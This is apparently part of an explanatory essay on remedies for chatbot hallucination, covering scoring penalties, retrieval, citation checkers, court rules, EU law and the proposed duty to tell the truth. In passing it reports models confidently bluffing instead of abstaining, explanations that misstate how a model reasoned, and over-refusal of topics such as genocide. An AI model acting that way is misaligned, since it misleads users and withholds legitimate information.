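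These checks also depend on volunteers. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that people read Wikipedia less, and write less for it, on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Meanwhile, some chatbots have begun to use an AI-written encyclopedia. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT found to be sourcing data from AI-generated content* reports that ChatGPT has drawn on Grokipedia, from Elon Musk's company xAI, for more obscure questions. Readers are least likely to notice a mistake on such subjects.

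Wikipedia now has an article on bixonimania that describes the disease as fake, so a chatbot that searches for the name can find the correction as well as the hoax.

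## Remedies by developers, publishers, courts and lawmakers

Wikipedia's editors can delete a false claim, but they can't stop a chatbot from inventing it or a journal from printing it. Developers can make false answers less common, publishers and courts can catch some of them before anyone relies on them, and lawmakers can hold companies responsible for their models' answers. All of these remedies have drawbacks, and researchers have tested few of them on 2026 models.

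### What developers can change

To discourage guessing, Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks to deduct points for wrong answers, which would target confident falsehoods such as invented birthdays. Changing the scoring takes little effort. The main drawback is that users would lose some right answers along with the wrong ones.

Suppose a model is given 100 questions. It estimates a 95% chance of being correct for each of 60 answers and a 50% chance for each of the other 40, and these estimates are accurate. The table compares answering every question with abstaining whenever the estimate is below 75%.

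| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 77 | 23 | 0 |
| Abstains when less than 75% sure | 57 | 3 | 40 |

Abstaining prevents 20 wrong answers but also withholds 20 right ones. Most people would probably accept that trade-off for questions about medicine doses but not for questions about films, so a single threshold for every subject would serve some users badly.

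The trade-off also gets worse if the model misjudges its confidence. Marchal and colleagues cite studies from 2020 to 2023 in which models tended to be overconfident. If the model in the example were right on only 80% of the 60 questions it answers, it would still give 12 wrong answers. Li and colleagues point to a possible solution, a training method by Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) that rewards models for recognising their limits and seeking help instead of bluffing.

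Current models provide only indirect evidence about the effect of penalising wrong answers. The best scores on AA-Omniscience, which applies such a penalty, rose sharply between November 2025 and September 2026. But the best models could also answer more questions correctly by then, and when Claude Fable 5.1 couldn't, it still usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. To isolate the effect of the penalty, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with it and one without.

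Developers can also use retrieval, in which a model searches for sources before it answers. Retrieval fills gaps in what the model learned in training and gives readers links to check. In the HalluHard test, web search halved the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5.

A model that retrieves sources can still make false claims if it misreads them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, describe asking Microsoft's Bing chatbot in December 2023 why Boris Johnson was indicted. Johnson had never been indicted, but the chatbot described an invented scandal and linked to a Financial Times article about the troubles of both Johnson and Donald Trump. Developers could catch some of these mistakes, and some of the unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews, by having a second program compare each claim with the page cited for it.

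Instead of abstaining, a model can answer and show its uncertainty. In the example above, the model could give all 40 doubtful answers with a warning, and users who checked them could keep the 20 correct ones. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the words "I'm not sure, but…" made people more accurate but less inclined to use the system. How much such warnings help in practice again depends on how well a model can estimate its own confidence.

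### How publishers can check references

Writing used to take enough effort that a text was some evidence its author had thought about it. Li and colleagues argue that generative AI has changed this by making plausible text easier to produce than to assess. An author can paste in an invented reference in a second, while a reviewer may need several minutes to establish that it doesn't exist. Software can do much of this checking by looking up each reference in databases of published research and flagging those without a match.

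False alarms are a serious problem for reference checkers because invented references are rare. Suppose 0.3% of a million references are invented, which is close to Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central. A checker that catches 90% of the invented references and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones would flag 2,700 invented references and 9,970 real ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
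|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 2,700 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Real | 9,970 | 987,030 | 997,000 |

The checker wrongly flags only 1% of real references. But real references outnumber invented ones by more than 300 to one, so nearly four in five of the references it flags are real.

The same checker would look excellent if tested on references from a chatbot, which are fake far more often. If 40% of a million such references were invented, 98% of those the checker flagged would be fake. A publisher choosing a checker therefore needs to know how it performs on published papers, and can learn little about that from a test on chatbots' references.

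In İlter's corrected audit, the first automatic search flagged 49 references as possible fakes, but only five were fabricated. The search missed eight other fakes because their titles resembled those of real works. İlter found those eight only by reviewing every doubtful reference, which meant checking about 25 for each fake.

Publishers could reduce false alarms as İlter did, by working from authors' editable files and never treating a failed lookup as evidence that a work doesn't exist.

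When a checker flags a reference, the journal should first ask the author about it. If the checker wrongly flags 1% of real references, a journal that automatically rejected flagged papers would turn away about 39% of honest papers with 50 references. Authors can easily send a link to an article they have read, but if the article was invented, they have to remove or correct the reference.

Authors can also screen their references before they submit a paper. Naser built a program that scores how suspicious a reference looks from its text alone. Given one invented and one real reference, it rates the invented one as more suspicious about 88% of the time, or 83% if the references come from a model that was not in its training data. The program can help authors decide what to check first, but it is far too unreliable to justify an accusation. Naser also found that 95.6% of the works cited by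 at least three models were real. An author who kept only such works would still have about two bad references in a list of 50, and would probably lose many less famous papers.

Penalties are meant to make authors more careful, but their likelihood may matter more than their severity. At the time of the Lancet audit, publishers had acted on so few of the affected papers that even a harsh rule would have given careless authors little to fear. If journals checked every manuscript and returned those with confirmed fake citations, they would reach far more of these authors and do less harm to anyone they accused wrongly. Severe penalties would also fall disproportionately on inexperienced researchers, who cite invented works more often.

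### Disclosure rules and free tools in court

Courts already fine lawyers who cite invented cases, but by then the other side has usually spent time searching for those cases. Some judges have tried to prevent the problem with disclosure rules. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked whatever it wrote. Other American judges issued similar orders. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed a similar rule but decided in 2024 not to adopt it.

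Disclosure can help a judge decide which filings to check, but only if most filings don't involve AI. Hicks cites a 2026 report that most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools at work, and a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms for the summer) used AI at their firms. If 90 out of 100 briefs disclose AI use, a judge who checks only those 90 saves little time.

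Lawyers may not know what to disclose, as State v. Smith showed in Nebraska. A better rule would require lawyers to confirm that they have read every case they cite. It would also cover human mistakes, and it would add little work for careful lawyers, who do this already.

Free tools make such checks easier, especially for people without lawyers. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs a website where anyone can look up a citation and read the case. Hicks, who writes for the organisation, writes that developers can also use its service to check every citation in a brief at once against more than 18 million in its collection. Users can connect some AI assistants to the same collection, so that the assistant looks up real cases instead of guessing.

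A court could run every new filing through this kind of check, but like a journal, it would get false alarms, because no collection contains every case. The check also can't show that a real case supports the argument, so a careless lawyer could pass it by replacing an invented case with a real but irrelevant one. Finding out whether a later court has overturned a case usually requires a paid service, although the Free Law Project is building a free alternative and testing it with help from more than 80 volunteer legal experts.

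It isn't clear how much these tools have contributed to the apparent fall in recorded cases.

### False statements about people under EU data protection law

In the EU, someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a murderer may be able to use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations handle information about individuals. Its accuracy principle requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", and people have a right to have errors about themselves corrected. These rules cover only information about individuals, so they don't help a company that loses customers because of a false answer, or a patient who reads about an invented disease.

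The privacy group noyb has brought complaints against OpenAI under this principle. One, from April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. The better-known complaint, from March 2025, concerns the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT described as having murdered his children. Noyb filed it in Norway, but by October 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission was handling it, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*.

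Regulators first have to decide whether an invented statement about someone is personal data. Jansen argues that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional, which can be hard to separate. Wachter and colleagues reproduce a biography of one of them that ChatGPT wrote in the style of a pirate. Readers wouldn't take the pirate talk literally, but they might well believe the place of birth, which was wrong.

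A language model's errors are also difficult to correct. If an airline stores the wrong date of birth, it can change one entry in its records. Li and colleagues point out that the right to correction assumes that someone can locate the error, whereas a model's answers vary with the wording of the question and from one attempt to the next. A developer could block all answers about the person affected, but that would also suppress true information. Prevention may therefore be more practical. Sweden's data protection authority discusses preventive measures such as retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review.

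### What the AI Act and the Digital Services Act cover

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, also contains an accuracy requirement, but only for high-risk systems in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. A general-purpose chatbot has to meet it only when someone uses it in one of those areas. Li and colleagues object that this leaves out important everyday uses, such as asking about a health problem or summarising a legal document. (They also mention evaluating CVs, although employment is on their own list of high-risk areas.)

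Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have extra duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act's code of practice lists dangers such as cybercrime and the design of chemical weapons but, according to Li and colleagues, leaves out hallucination. Companies must also tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, but this doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular answer is true.

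More broadly, Li and colleagues complain that EU law concentrates on factual errors and misses other harms. The one-sided answer about the minimum wage, for example, contains no false personal data, so the GDPR's accuracy principle doesn't apply. The AI Act prohibits manipulation only when it causes significant harm, and Li and colleagues think regulators would also have to prove that someone intended it, so a misleading selection of true facts would probably fall outside both laws.

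They are right about this gap, but it is hard to say what a law should require instead. Li and colleagues suggest "epistemic impact assessments" and "pluralism audits" but don't explain how an auditor would score them. If an auditor expected several viewpoints on every subject, a chatbot would have to present vaccine myths alongside the evidence. Marchal and colleagues propose a more useful standard, under which a system should be able to explain why experts disagree on a question, but also recognise when they agree despite a vocal fringe.

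The Digital Services Act (DSA) could cover more of these harms because it requires very large online services to assess and reduce the risks they create for society. In 2024 Wachter and colleagues thought the DSA was unlikely to apply to developers of language models, since a model creates content instead of hosting what other people write. But on 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. By January 2027 OpenAI must comply with extra duties, including assessing risks to elections, public security, fundamental rights and users' physical and mental well-being, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

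ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) rests on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that it is unclear how far the rules cover ordinary chat, which doesn't always involve a web search. They see a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If chat stays outside the rules, the DSA would cover answers based on a search but not those the model gives from memory, which are probably wrong more often.

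The DSA doesn't require any particular answer to be true. Its most useful contribution may be better evidence, because approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study risks to society. They could ask for data on how often people raise a subject or how many answers draw on a false page, neither of which an outside audit can measure. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, already uses this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm news sites because fewer people click through to them.

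### Careless speech and a duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues want to go further and create a legal duty for developers to make their models' answers truthful. They worry less about obvious hallucinations than about "careless speech", their term for plausible, confident answers that lack appropriate care for the truth. Such answers often contain small errors that only an expert would notice.

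An answer is careless speech if it responds to a factual question, an average user would reasonably take it as true, and it has at least one of seven defects. It may contain a false statement, rely on a single school of thought, omit essential context or give no sign of uncertainty. It may also lack references, give references it isn't based on, or summarise its sources wrongly.

ChatGPT once listed explicit consent as a necessary legal basis for processing personal data under the GDPR, but consent is only one of several possible bases. A shopkeeper who believed this mistake might ask customers to sign unnecessary forms, which would do little harm. But if thousands of people repeated it in guides and training courses, later readers and models could learn it from them. Wachter and colleagues are most concerned about this gradual damage to shared knowledge, for which ordinary lawsuits are a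 poor remedy because no single person loses much.

Existing EU duties to tell the truth mostly apply to particular professions, sectors and public bodies. Wachter and colleagues look for ways to extend them. For instance, if people come to use chatbots as reference works, lawmakers could borrow from the rules on accurate records in archives and libraries. The researchers also cite a case in which a German federal court held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. This comparison is weaker because careless speech, unlike defamation, often doesn't harm an identifiable person.

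Under the proposed duty, developers would have to minimise careless speech, align their models with the truth and draw on a more representative range of sources. The definition of careless speech is too broad to enforce because, read literally, it covers a chatbot that says Paris is the capital of France without giving a reference. A narrower duty might require developers to measure error rates in fields such as medicine and law, publish the results and correct the errors that users report. Restaurants have a similar duty to follow hygiene rules, even though they can't guarantee that no customer will fall ill.

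### Who decides what is true

A duty to tell the truth requires someone to judge whether a developer has met it. Wachter and colleagues don't tie careless speech to any one theory of truth, and they accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether an answer counts as careless speech. They want open, democratic processes to guide how developers align models with the truth. Such processes could decide which kinds of sources a model should consult or how many errors a society will tolerate, but they can't settle factual questions such as whether a drug works.

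This objection is weak for many hallucinations, because checking whether a court case exists doesn't require a theory of truth. It is much stronger for one-sided or oversimplified answers, where judges would have to decide which omissions matter. Li and colleagues think the law neglects these same harms. Lawmakers may therefore have to choose between a duty that courts can enforce and one that covers all the harms its supporters care about.

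Regulation could also threaten free expression. A government that could fine a company for untrue answers about a war or an election would be tempted to define the truth in its own favour. Li and colleagues recognise that too much state interference could look like censorship, but add that without regulation, private companies control the infrastructure of public debate. Rules about testing and correction give governments less power over what a chatbot may say than rules about individual answers would. But Li and colleagues warn that even these rules, if they focus too heavily on accuracy, could push companies towards "safer" answers.

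If companies can be fined for false answers but not for refusals, they might also respond by making their models refuse more questions. Wachter and colleagues note that restrictions developers add to prevent hateful output can already stop models from discussing genocide or historical violence against ethnic groups, which could in effect erase these events from the history users learn.

NewsGuard found in its audits that as chatbots stopped declining to answer questions about false claims, they repeated more of those claims but also debunked more. Bringing the refusals back would prevent some falsehoods but also many corrections. A regulator that measures errors should therefore measure refusals as well.

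### Proposals for the whole information environment

Some proposals cover the channels that carry information as well as the models. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, focus on AI systems that can gather, assess and publish information with little supervision. They set three standards for trusting such a system: competence, falsifiability and what they call epistemically virtuous behaviour.

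To show competence, a system would have to pass tests in each field before it is widely used, including tests of how well it keeps up with events. For example, a system that learns there is a new pope should also update what it reports about the Church's views. Falsifiability means people can check a conclusion and prove it wrong, so the system should list its evidence and state what would change the conclusion. Virtuous behaviour includes avoiding false statements, acknowledging the limits of its knowledge and revising claims when evidence changes.

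These standards are sensible, but they can conflict with ease of use. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which people ignored complex explanations or trusted a system more just because it gave an explanation. A model's account of its reasoning may also differ from how it reached the answer, so an explanation could make a wrong answer more convincing without making it easier to check.

Marchal and colleagues also propose shared infrastructure that no single developer could provide alone:

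| Proposal | Possible benefit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Signed records of who made a text or image, and with what tools | Readers can trace a claim to its origin | A signature doesn't show that the claim is true |
| Verified identities for AI systems | Websites can limit what each system may do | Others could use the records for surveillance |
| "Knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections that people have vetted | Models and readers have a reliable reference | Someone must choose the contents and keep them current |
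| Public logs of major model updates and retracted answers | People can find out that an earlier answer was false | Many will never look |

Signed records are the most developed remedy. An industry standard, C2PA, already exists, but many companies don't use it. Partial adoption could increase the liar's dividend, because a politician could dismiss a genuine photograph for lacking a record. Even full adoption wouldn't have prevented the bixonimania hoax, since a valid signature on the fake preprints would have confirmed only who posted them.

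The other proposals remain largely untested as remedies for false answers. Marchal and colleagues suggest simulating an information environment before releasing new systems into it, which would be a good way to start testing. Researchers could add an invented disease to a closed collection of web pages, give some models access to a vetted medical archive as well, and compare how often each group repeats the hoax. They would also need a real disease too new to appear in the archive, to check whether the models wrongly dismissed it.
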